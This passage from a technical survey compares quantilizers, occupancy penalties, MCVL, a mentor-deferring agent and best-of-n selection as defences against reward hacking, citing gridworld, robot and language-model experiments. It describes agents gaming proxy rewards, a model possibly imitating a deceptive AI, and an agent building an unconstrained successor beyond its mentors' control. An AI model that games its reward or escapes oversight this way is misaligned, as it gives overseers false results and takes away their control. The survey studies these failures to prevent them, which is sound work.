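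Max-Min has a practical advantage here, because a designer can calculate its worst-case reward without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues say that they chose r this way, and all four Max-Min results above use the values they chose. In the tomato environment, however, they used r = 0.4, although r = 0.2 had a better reported worst case. The agent with r = 0.4 spent less time in situations the reference policy never visits, which might justify the choice. With r = 0.2, the true reward would have been 7.79, still above the reference policy's.

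A weakness of the rule is that assuming a higher correlation usually makes the worst case look better for the same policy. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and estimating the correlation, r, from that.

### When no penalty is right

A penalty can separate a good policy from an exploit only if the exploit is far enough from trusted behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues tested how often this holds in four gridworlds.

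- In Box Moving, the cell that gives extra points moves the box down instead of up.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. The observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, but the true reward always does.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for each rock in the goal area from −1 to +10, although the designer still wants only diamonds there.

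For each of ten random seeds, they trained three agents. The "Frozen" agent trained in a version without the exploit and then stopped learning, the "Hacking" agent trained on the observed reward, and the "Oracle" agent trained on the true reward. They then scored each agent by its observed return minus λ times its divergence from the Frozen agent, and checked whether any positive λ gave the Oracle the highest score.

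Suppose the observed returns are 10 for Frozen, 14 for the Oracle and 30 for Hacking, and the Oracle's divergence from Frozen is 2. The Oracle beats Frozen only if λ is below 2. If Hacking's divergence is 12, the Oracle beats Hacking when λ is above 1.6, so a λ of 1.8 works. If Hacking's divergence is only 3, λ would have to be both above 16 and below 2, so no value works.

The table gives the percentage of seeds for which some λ worked. The original policies were deterministic, so Opryshko and colleagues made them random in two ways. The softmax policies chose higher-valued actions more often, and the ε-greedy policies replaced 5 percent of choices with random ones.

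| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A workable λ existed in only about a quarter of cases, and never in Rocks and Diamonds. The results depend heavily on the somewhat arbitrary choice of how to randomize the policies.

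The test is also harder than the one in the ORPO experiments, because it requires the penalty to favour the best policy. A penalty that ranks the Oracle below Frozen might still lead an agent to a fourth policy that improves on Frozen. No agent trained with the penalty in this test, but Laidlaw and colleagues trained one in a similar tomato world and it did well. The table is therefore evidence that a penalty can rule out the best behaviour, but not that it prevents all improvement.

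#### Screening experience instead of behaviour

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). It doesn't limit how far the agent can move from its starting policy, but it controls what the agent learns from. The agent first learns to predict rewards from a set of experiences that contain no exploits. When it later gets a reward that differs from its prediction, it takes the following steps.

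1. Make two copies of the agent.
2. Train one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
3. Score both resulting policies by the current predictions of reward.
4. Keep the new experience only if including it does not lower the score.

In Rocks and Diamonds, if the agent learned from the +10 reward, it would start collecting rocks. Its current predictions still assign a rock −1, so a policy of collecting rocks scores badly and the agent discards the experience.

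MCVL earned true reward comparable to the Oracle's in all four gridworlds and in the three simulated robot tasks with added bonuses, while the ordinary learners gamed the reward. In the robot tasks, MCVL also did much better than the Frozen agent, but it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary learner.

Much of this success comes from the initial data. When the researchers froze the reward predictions and dropped the screening, the agent still matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. For the gridworlds, they collected the initial data in versions without the exploit, which a designer could build only by knowing the exploit. For the robots, initial data from random behaviour was enough. In Tomato Watering, MCVL also needed an accurate model of the world, unaffected by the bucket.

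The method doesn't help if the agent learns to value the exploit from experience that doesn't include it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where an agent that has learned that boosts are valuable would also value circling to collect them. The same would probably happen in Mountain Car-RR, where an agent learns that being on the right earns reward even when it drives as intended, and in Osei's cleaning grid if the sensor reading were the only reward.

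### Does staying near a trusted policy beat copying it and ignoring it?

For ORPO and Max-Min, copying the trusted policy means running the reference policy unchanged. The equivalent in the corrupted-reward grid is staying on a random tile, and in the MCVL experiments it is running the Frozen agent. Ignoring the trusted policy means training on the observed reward alone.

| Method | Better than ignoring? | Better than copying? | Who or what set its strength? |
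|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among high-reward states | Yes | Clearly, with two or four goal tiles | Three fixed thresholds |
| ORPO, in its original tests | In all four tasks | In all four tasks | Researchers, using the true reward |
| Max-Min | No direct test | In all four tasks | Researchers, mainly using the worst case |
| MCVL | In all seven tasks | In the three robot tasks | No distance penalty |

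As in Carey's study, staying near trusted behaviour beat ignoring it in every experiment that compared the two, often by a very large margin. It also beat copying that behaviour in several experiments, but much less reliably, as the results for different assumed correlations show. MCVL only partly fits this approach, because it relies on a trusted set of rewards instead of a trusted policy.

Carey found that quantilizers did better than copying in only one of three environments. Part of the difference may be that his quantilizers learned from a fraction of a fixed set of recordings, while the penalized agents could practise for as long as the researchers allowed and so use the proxy to improve without discarding any data. The reference policies in traffic and glucose also left much room for improvement, whereas Carey's own runs in Mountain Car may have left little.

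Training an ORPO agent with Carey's recordings as its reference would distinguish between these explanations. The discriminator needs only samples of trusted behaviour, which human demonstrations could supply. If the agent beat the imitator in Mountain Car-RR, filtering and cloning would probably explain the quantilizer's weakness there. If it also lingered on the right-hand hill, the proxy would be the more likely cause.

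## Does the guarantee hold over many decisions and under strong selection?

The guarantee holds over many decisions if a quantilizer selects among whole episodes, but not if it selects separately at every step. It still holds under strong selection, but it weakens as selection gets stronger, because a rare exploit can become the only thing the agent does.

### Selecting at every step

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step the agent picks from the top half of what the demonstrators would do there. Each choice is then at most twice as likely as it was for the demonstrators. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so some sequence could become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks whole episodes makes no sequence more than twice as likely.

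The difference matters when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose a clerk can approve or hold each of 20 small payments and approves each one half the time. Approving all 20 would empty the account, and the clerk does this about once in a million episodes. If approving scores higher at every step, an agent that quantilizes each step approves all 20 payments every time, whereas an agent that quantilizes whole episodes does so at most about once in 524,000 episodes.

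A designer could keep the overall limit at 2 by selecting very weakly at each step. This would require q to be about 0.966 for 20 steps and about 0.9965 for the 200 steps of Mountain Car, so each choice would be almost pure imitation.

Selecting whole episodes has the different drawback of achieving little in long tasks. Suppose the 20 steps are unrelated games that the demonstrators win half the time, with a reward of 1 per win. They average 10 wins, and the top half of their episodes averages about 11.8. An agent that quantilizes each game separately wins all 20. Over 2,000 games, selecting the top half of episodes raises the average by less than 2 percent, because the share of games won varies less between longer episodes. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

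Carey's recipe ranks and selects complete runs, but his cloned network chooses one step at a time, without information about which recorded run it is following. Suppose two selected runs pass through the same situation. One player does A before it and C after it, and the other does B before it and D after it. The clone may do A and then D, which neither player did. Even a perfect clone can therefore exceed the limit of 1/q on whole sequences.

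A perfect clone still has a weaker guarantee if its input includes the time step and the environment is deterministic. It then reaches each situation at each time exactly as often as the selected demonstrators did, which is at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did overall.

### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal policy puts a price on how far this kind of ratio rises. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent plays a game against an opponent:

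1. The agent chooses a policy π, which earns a known reward R(s) in each state s.
2. The opponent chooses a penalty P(s) for each state. No penalty can be negative, and the average penalty of a trusted reference policy, σ, can be at most 1.
3. The agent's score is its average of R − ηP, where η sets how serious the penalties are.

The quantilal policy is the one with the best score against the worst penalty, which means that it maximizes

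(expected reward) − η × (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

Here Z_π(s) is the share of time that π spends in state s, usually with later steps counting for less, and Z_σ(s) is the same for the reference policy. The formula follows because the opponent does best by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s). If the reference policy spends 1 percent of its time in that state, the opponent can set the penalty there to 100. An agent that spends 5 percent of its time there then pays an average penalty of 5, equal to the ratio. If the agent enters a state that the reference policy never visits, the penalty has no limit.

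This has the same form as the single-decision guarantee E_Q[U] − k/q, with η replacing k and the largest ratio replacing 1/q. If the proxy overstates the true reward by η on average under the reference policy, the agent's true reward is at least its score.

An ordinary quantilizer could choose any distribution over states, but here the agent can choose only distributions that some policy can produce, so the quantilal policy isn't generally a sample from the top fraction of anything.

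#### Why the policy has to randomize

When a reward is known and correct, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. A quantilal policy may have to be random, because committing to one option concentrates the agent's time and raises the largest ratio. Suppose the agent chooses one of three rooms and stays there, and that η = 2.

| Room | Reward | Reference policy's share of time |
|---|---|---|
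| A | 10 | 0.25 |
| B | 9 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 |

Always choosing A earns 10, but the ratio is 4, so the agent's score is 10 − 8 = 2. Always choosing B scores 1, and always choosing C scores −2. Choosing A half the time and B the other half earns 9.5 with a ratio of only 2, so it scores 5.5. The reference policy scores 3.75.

#### Computing it

A computer can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The unknowns are the time the agent spends on each pair of state and action, and t, the largest ratio of the agent's time in any state to the reference policy's. The goal is to maximize the expected reward minus ηt. This goal, the environment's rules, and the requirement that no state's ratio exceed t are all linear in the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial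 time.

The policy also doesn't need a memory. If it makes different choices in the same state depending on what happened earlier, the designer can replace those choices with their average for that state and time step, and the agent will spend as much time in each state as before.

The method needs a complete table of the environment and the share of time the reference policy spends in each state. A designer would have neither for Hopper, whose states are continuous, or for Video Pinball, where the agent sees a screen. The occupancy penalties in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues are similar but more practical, although they penalize an average over the ratios instead of the largest one.

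#### Penalties that add up

All of this assumes that each state has its own hidden penalty and that the total hidden loss is the sum of these penalties, regardless of the order or combination of states. Under this assumption, the agent can win all 20 unrelated games while at most doubling the hidden loss. The sequence of 20 wins becomes a million times more likely, but this does no extra harm if no loss depends on the whole sequence.

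The clerk's payments violate the assumption if a state records only the current payment, because the harm comes from approving all 20. If the designer added the account balance to the state, the limit would apply to the time the account spends empty. If the state included the entire history, the ratio would apply to whole sequences again, and the agent could improve no faster than one that quantilizes episodes. The assumption therefore improves performance only to the extent that the designer can rule out harmful combinations.

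Video Pinball-RR fits it fairly well, because the penalty depends on how much time the ball spends between the bumpers. An agent whose largest ratio is 10 could keep the ball there for at most ten times the demonstrators' share of time, however long the game lasts.

### How rare must an exploit be?

Suppose a share e of the base distribution consists of exploits, and that they have the highest proxy rewards. A q-quantilizer multiplies their probability by 1/q until they fill the selection, so their share of its behaviour is

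e/q, up to a maximum of 1.

| Exploits among the demonstrators | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The exploits' share can be lower if some honest behaviour scores higher than they do. But in the situation shown in the table, a quantilizer always picks an exploit when q is at most e.

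Repeated use also increases the risk. With one exploit in 10,000 demonstrations and q = 0.01, each episode has a 1 percent chance of an exploit. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance of at least one exploit is about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for the demonstrators.

Checking that exploits are rare enough takes a lot of data. If a designer inspects n random demonstrations and finds no exploits, the true share of exploits could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Carey's largest collection has 3,835 runs. Even if none contained an exploit, a 0.01-quantilizer could exploit in nearly 8 percent of its episodes. To lower this figure to 1 percent, the designer would have to inspect about 30,000 runs and find no exploits.

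### Where the hidden losses lie

An intermediate q worked best in the earlier example, but sometimes no q works, because the only way to raise the proxy is to do harm. A natural reply is that the proxy is at fault in that case. A designer who knew the size of the hidden loss would also find that plain imitation gives the best guarantee.

One alternative is to keep every behaviour whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, regardless of their share of the base distribution. This excludes mediocre behaviour but makes it more likely that only exploits remain. In the earlier four-behaviour example, the exploit had a proxy reward of 10 and the others had 2, 4 and 6. An agent that keeps everything within 10 percent of the maximum would keep only the exploit and get a true reward of −20.

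Capping the proxy makes this design safer. A designer might ask for one paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave suitable wire and tools within the agent's reach. If a person can see a safe way to do the job, there are probably many similar ways that score about as well.

In the example with four behaviours, capping the proxy at 4 makes the ordinary behaviour, the skilled behaviour and the exploit tie for the top score. If the agent divides its choices among them in proportion to the base distribution, its expected true reward is 3.88 for any q up to 0.5. That equals the best result of any quantilizer in the original example, without the designer having to choose q carefully. The cap still has to be chosen, however. A cap of 10 would change nothing, and a cap of 2 would make the agent imitate the base distribution.

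### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with little output?

A more sweeping objection is that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 7 bits for q = 0.01 and 20 bits for q = 0.000001. On this view, if limiting a powerful system's output doesn't make it safe, quantilizing won't either.

A plan that takes n bits to describe has probability at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ under a base distribution that favours short descriptions, so a quantilizer with a q of about that size will do at least as well as the plan. Conversely, a maximizer could use a fixed random-number generator to produce a list of plans from the base distribution. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ plans long, it almost certainly contains one from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, and the maximizer needs only about n bits to give that plan's position.

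How worrying this is depends on the base distribution. If it consists of random motor commands, a humanoid robot meant to make coffee will nearly always twitch on the floor, and only an extremely small q will produce coffee. The equivalent maximizer then has enough bits to describe elaborate plans of its own. If the base distribution instead consists of people operating the robot by remote control, and they succeed half the time, q = 0.25 is small enough, and the equivalent maximizer has two bits, enough only to choose among four human attempts.

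With a human base distribution, the comparison is fairly reassuring, because a maximizer that picks the best of 1/q human attempts chooses a top-scoring exploit no more often than a q-quantilizer does.

The equivalence also holds only to within a fixed number of bits, and each extra bit doubles the possible density ratio. Ten extra bits would hardly change the size of a computer file, but they would weaken the quantilizer's guarantee about a thousandfold.

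### Selecting among a model's imitations

A generative model trained on human behaviour could supply the base distribution, but strong selection would then favour outputs that no actual person would have produced. Suppose a designer asks such a model for the work of a good and capable biologist. With mild selection, the output resembles what a capable biologist might write. With stronger selection, it may resemble that biologist's best work, or the work of someone more capable than anyone alive. The model could also be imitating a deceptive AI system that pretends to be a good biologist. On this view, quantilizing does little to make generative models more useful for safety, because selecting for more ability makes the output correspondingly less safe.

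The best reply to this objection is that quantilizers were proposed to improve on maximizers, not on generative models. They help when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. Anyone who gives this reply accepts most of the objection, because whether the base distribution is safe then matters more than the exact choice of q.

MIRI mentions targeted impact, Taylor's term for a possible way around the trade-off. The designer requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a specified domain. The agent might then gain much of the benefit of maximizing without proportionally more harm. This would help only if the designer could identify in advance where the harm might occur.

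Accurate imitation can also leave nothing to select between. If a person nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, a good model predicts that action with near certainty, and the top 1 percent of its predictions are the same as the rest. The variety in a less accurate model's predictions may come from its own errors, in which case selection picks among those errors rather than among human choices.

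### Deriving the strength of selection

One proposed remedy for the temptation to keep lowering q is to derive the strength of selection from the designer's beliefs about the proxy's errors. The designer specifies a probability distribution over possible true rewards. The agent never updates this distribution, and chooses the mix of policies with the highest lower limit on true reward.

The result resembles a quantilizer. If a high-scoring policy's density ratio is below the largest in the mix, moving probability to it from the lowest-scoring policy raises the score without raising that maximum. The policies that remain in the best mix therefore keep their relative frequencies from the base distribution, apart from any at the threshold. The match isn't always exact, because the ranking uses the lower limit instead of the proxy reward, and that limit can change with the mix.

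The advantage of this rule is that selection strengthens only when the proxy improves. Policies whose rewards the proxy overstates still gain a little, but the amount of gaming should stay roughly constant as the proxy gets better. However, the rule depends on the designer's beliefs, so a designer who underestimates the hidden loss will still select too strongly.

The multiplication problem returns in long tasks. To plan efficiently, the agent would probably have to split the distribution over policies into separate choices, and it could seldom do so exactly. A 1 percent error in the density ratio at every step could grow to a factor of 7 over 200 steps. The agent could correct for this by calculating how likely each finished plan is under the base distribution and rejecting some of the plans it generates too often. It is still an open question whether this would be practical for long tasks.

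### An agent that defers to mentors

A quantilizer only does things its demonstrators have done, but it can repeat their rare mistakes far more often than they did. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that maximizes reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or an AI policy, when its prospects look bad.

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. At each step, it estimates the value of its best plan, which is the average reward it expects, weighting later rewards less. If the estimate is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time to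 learn from what mentors do.

#### The capability theorem

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At every step, take the value that the best mentor could achieve from the agent's current position, subtract the value that the agent will achieve, and square the difference, counting it as 0 if the agent does better. Over the first T steps, the expected sum of these squares grows no faster than about

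T^(2/3) × ln T.

Since this grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall tends to zero. The theorem assumes that the agent considers the true environment possible and that the true rewards are never negative. It covers only mentors that have a reasonable chance of being chosen. It compares futures from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost.

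Ebtekar and Cohen describe the result as regret of order T^(2/3+ε), for any small positive ε. This bound applies to the sum of the squared shortfalls and to the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably behind. It implies that the sum of the shortfalls themselves grows no faster than about T^(5/6), which is still slower than T.

The bound has large constants. One of its terms is 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3), which for L = 1,000 exceeds T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The sum of squares can't exceed T, so the bound adds no information before then. The agent may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem gives no evidence that it would.

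Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the average number of times the agent defers for safety stays bounded, however long it runs. Random deferrals also become rarer, but slowly. At step t, the agent starts one with probability t^(−1/3), and its length is proportional to ln t. If each reward counts 1 percent less than the one before, mentors would still be in control about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and about 4 percent after a trillion.

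#### The safety theorem

The safety theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognize from the record of the agent's actions and observations. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event E. There is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent's maximizing part never causes E before a mentor has done so.

This is because the agent considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Some of them match all its experience so far but give a reward of −L forever once E happens. If E is simple, these environments have a substantial combined weight, p. The value after E is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With p = 0.001, this is −1 or lower once L reaches 1,999. The agent can foresee this, so it either avoids actions that would cause E or hands over control.

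The theorem assumes this particular way of weighting environments, and it protects people only if the mentors never cause the event E. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the L required, which makes the agent more cautious about everything else. The protection also weakens once E has occurred enough times. If L is 100 times the required minimum, the maximizing part can't be responsible for any of the first nine occurrences of E, but the theorem no longer rules out the tenth. A quantilizer's limit of 1/q doesn't weaken in this way, so it protects better against exploits that demonstrators occasionally use.

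#### What stands in the way

No computer can run the agent exactly, because the agent would have to consider every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, but they report no experiments. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If curing a disease required something simple that no mentor had ever done, the agent would avoid doing it. More adventurous mentors might help, but only if someone could show that they were safe. A mentor may also have to take over in a situation it would never have got into by itself.

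Ebtekar and Cohen's last concern is that the agent might build a successor without the agent's constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Their theorem implies that this should not happen if a short program could detect from the agent's record that it was building a successor, and if L were large enough. The theorem does not rule it out if the agent could build one through a long series of ordinary-looking steps that only a complicated program would recognize.

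## Does the comparison carry over to language models?

The comparison partly carries over to language models. All three agents have close counterparts there, but the quantilizer's is only approximate, so the evidence about it is indirect. Using a proxy reward usually improves on plain imitation up to a point, after which stronger selection or longer training can undo the gain.

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it is an imitator. Developers often train it further on demonstrations of good answers, which is behavioural cloning with words instead of key presses. The proxy reward typically comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Training the language model to raise the reward model's score is reinforcement learning. The closest equivalent to a quantilizer is best-of-n, the sampling method described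 earlier, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

These labels fit more loosely than in Carey's experiments. Many of the base models below had further training to follow instructions, so they don't simply imitate people. The reinforcement learners also start from the imitator, whereas Carey's started without demonstrations.

### The bound on best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an answer only if it appears among the n draws. Each draw produces answer y with probability D(y), so the chance that y appears is at most n × D(y), and the chance that y is returned can't be higher. The density ratio is therefore at most n, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, write the best-of-n policy as n × D(y) times a factor that can't exceed 1, which gives the same limit.

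Suppose that no answer is better than its score suggests, and that the base model's average hidden loss is k. Best-of-n makes each answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so its expected hidden loss is at most nk. In the earlier example with four behaviours, k is 0.3 and best-of-10 chooses the exploit 9.6 percent of the time, so its expected hidden loss is about 2.9, just under the limit of 3. As with a quantilizer, the limit gets worse if the proxy can also understate an answer's value, as a reward model can.

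Best-of-n differs from a quantilizer in how it spreads its choices. If no two answers have the same score, an answer that beats a share u of the base model's answers has a density ratio of

n × u^(n−1).

For n = 10, this ratio is 10 at the top and about 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and 0 everywhere else. The table compares the quantilizer with best-of-10, which has the same worst-case limit, and with best-of-19, which gets the same average rank, where 1 is the top of the base model's answers and 0 is the bottom.

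| | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-10 | Best-of-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Average rank by proxy | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Chance of an answer from the top tenth | 100% | 65% | 86% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 2.30 | 1.40 | 2.00 |

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a rare exploit by nearly twice as much as a quantilizer with the same average rank, even though best-of-n has a lower KL divergence. A designer worried about rare exploits would therefore prefer the quantilizer to best-of-19, even though a comparison by KL divergence favors best-of-19.

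Both methods use only the order of the scores, so a higher proxy reward for the exploit wouldn't make best-of-10 choose it more often, though it would make the KL-penalized agent described earlier do so.

### How true reward changes with n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard early experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers, and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward. The starting policy was a language model trained on human demonstrations. They set its average true reward to 0, so a negative true reward means doing worse than imitation.

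With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization continued. For best-of-n, it closely followed

d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The divergence itself is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

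Under the formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the imitator's level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the decline can be slow as n increases. If the peak were at n = 20, for example, best-of-n would keep some advantage over imitation until n reached nearly 10,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same change in true reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward. In Carey's results, by contrast, the plain reinforcement learner did worse than the quantilizers in every environment. A faulty reward evidently causes much less trouble for an agent that starts from an imitator and stops near the peak than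 for one that starts from scratch and trains to the end.

Simple random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall in the true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then real, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Since the true reward fell, either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or the reward models had faults that the language model could exploit.

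Making the proxy reward model larger or training it on more comparisons raised the true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same size.

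Later work has found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct methods, which train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the approach with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its own formula accounts for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results, for both best-of-n and a softer form of selection. In all these experiments except those on direct methods, the "true" reward is a reward model's score, so the results show how proxies fail when judged by a better model, not by people.

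### Selecting among thousands of answers

Mathematics and multiple-choice questions provide a firmer true reward, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used them to test best-of-n with very large n. It also shows that the expected error on the chosen answer is at most √n × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square size of the proxy's error on the base model's answers. This bound grows more slowly than n, but with ε = 0.01 and a true reward between 0 and 1, it is already about 0.9 at n = 8,192. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, losses can grow at about this rate.

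They propose a method that separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It discards every answer whose score is below a cut-off, λ, and chooses each remaining answer with probability

D(y) × (score − λ)/β,

where β sets the strength and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Drawing more answers makes the method follow this formula more accurately but doesn't make it select more strongly. The formula is the exact solution to maximizing the score minus a χ² penalty, the kind of penalty that also worked well in the occupancy experiments.

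This is the closest any of these methods comes to a quantilizer. It has a cut-off, and its density ratio can't exceed roughly the highest possible score divided by β. Above the cut-off, however, the ratio rises with the score instead of staying level. In the example with four behaviours, β = 1.24 discards only the clumsy behaviour, as a 0.5-quantilizer does, but it makes the exploit about 6.5 times as common, while the quantilizer makes it twice as common. The expected true reward is 3.03, the best this method can achieve in the example, compared with 3.88 for the quantilizer.

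Jain and colleagues later ran the same method alongside best-of-n in a similar experiment. In both studies, the base model was a version of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the proxies were four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), the mathematics and chemistry sections of MMLU, and MATH (harder problems). The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model.

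| Task and reward model | Huang: best-of-8,192 | Huang: cut-off method | Jain: best-of-4,096 | Jain: cut-off method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma | 4.1 | 5.6 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 12.1 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K, Armo | 13.1 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| MMLU, OASST | −5.6 | −0.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, Gemma | 7.6 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| MMLU, Llama | 25.4 | 24.5 | −12.7 | 4.7 |
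| MMLU, Armo | 16.2 | 21.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| MATH, OASST | 3.3 | 3.4 | −5.2 | 1.6 |
| MATH, Gemma | 15.4 | 18.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH, Llama | 41.7 | 41.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| MATH, Armo | 21.7 | 26.7 | 6.1 | 7.8 |

Even with thousands of draws, best-of-n beat the base model in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The theoretical limit is therefore very loose here. It allows an error to become thousands of times as common, but these reward models' errors were mostly not concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. The cut-off method beat best-of-n in most comparisons and fell below the base model only once, by less than the margin of error. Many of the differences between the methods are also within that margin. Huang and colleagues report their method at its best β but best-of-n at a fixed n that was probably too large, so the comparison favors their method.

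The two studies' results differ sharply in places. With the Llama reward model on MMLU, best-of-n gained 25 percent in one study and lost 13 percent in the other, a far larger gap than chance would explain. Small differences in prompts or in the choice of questions may have large effects. The loss also fits poorly with Jain and colleagues' statement that hacking was most pronounced with the weaker reward models, since the Llama model is one of the two they call stronger.

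Jain and colleagues added random noise to the scores, mainly to hide whose preferences had trained the reward model. The noise also limits gaming, because the highest-scoring response is no longer always chosen. With the noise, best-of-4,096 stayed above the base model in all 12 combinations, although it gained less than ordinary best-of-n where the reward model was good.

### Choosing the strength of selection

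*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the point where the true reward peaks the hacking threshold. It offers a procedure, HedgeTune, that locates this point from a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, so that a designer can stop there. The search is simple because the true reward has at most one turning point for the methods HedgeTune covers.

The same work introduces best-of-Poisson, which takes a random number of draws with an average of μ + 1. Assuming only ranks matter, its highest density ratio is also μ + 1. A designer can therefore adjust this limit smoothly, for example to 4.5 by averaging 4.5 draws, instead of having to choose between 4 and 5.

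Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested this kind of calibration on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used a multiple-choice science test and a made-up proxy whose accuracy they controlled. They set the proxy's weight using 200 questions with known answers, then tested the result on 4,041 others. One version of their method, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, reduced the weight to zero when the proxy was right 40 percent of the time or less, about the level of guessing. That leaves plain imitation, the same result as in quantilizer theory when the proxy is uninformative. When the weight could be negative, a very bad proxy became useful again, because the answers it favored were reliably wrong.

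In a second experiment, four small language models jointly scored up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem. Wang and colleagues again used 200 problems with known answers to set the weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent and includes the best-performing of several best-of-n scoring rules for comparison.

| Model that wrote the answers | One answer at random | Best-of-n | Calibrated weights |
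|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Selection helped every model, but calibration added only a few more points, and none for the strongest model. Much of the gain for the weaker models probably came from Phi-3.5's scores of their answers. For Gemma-3's answers, Phi-3.5's score received a weight of 33.9, and the next highest weight was 10.2.

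Both HedgeTune and this calibration require some true rewards. These are easy to get for arithmetic, and 200 checked answers is not many. Both methods are harder to use when an expert needs hours to check an answer, or when the exploit is too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

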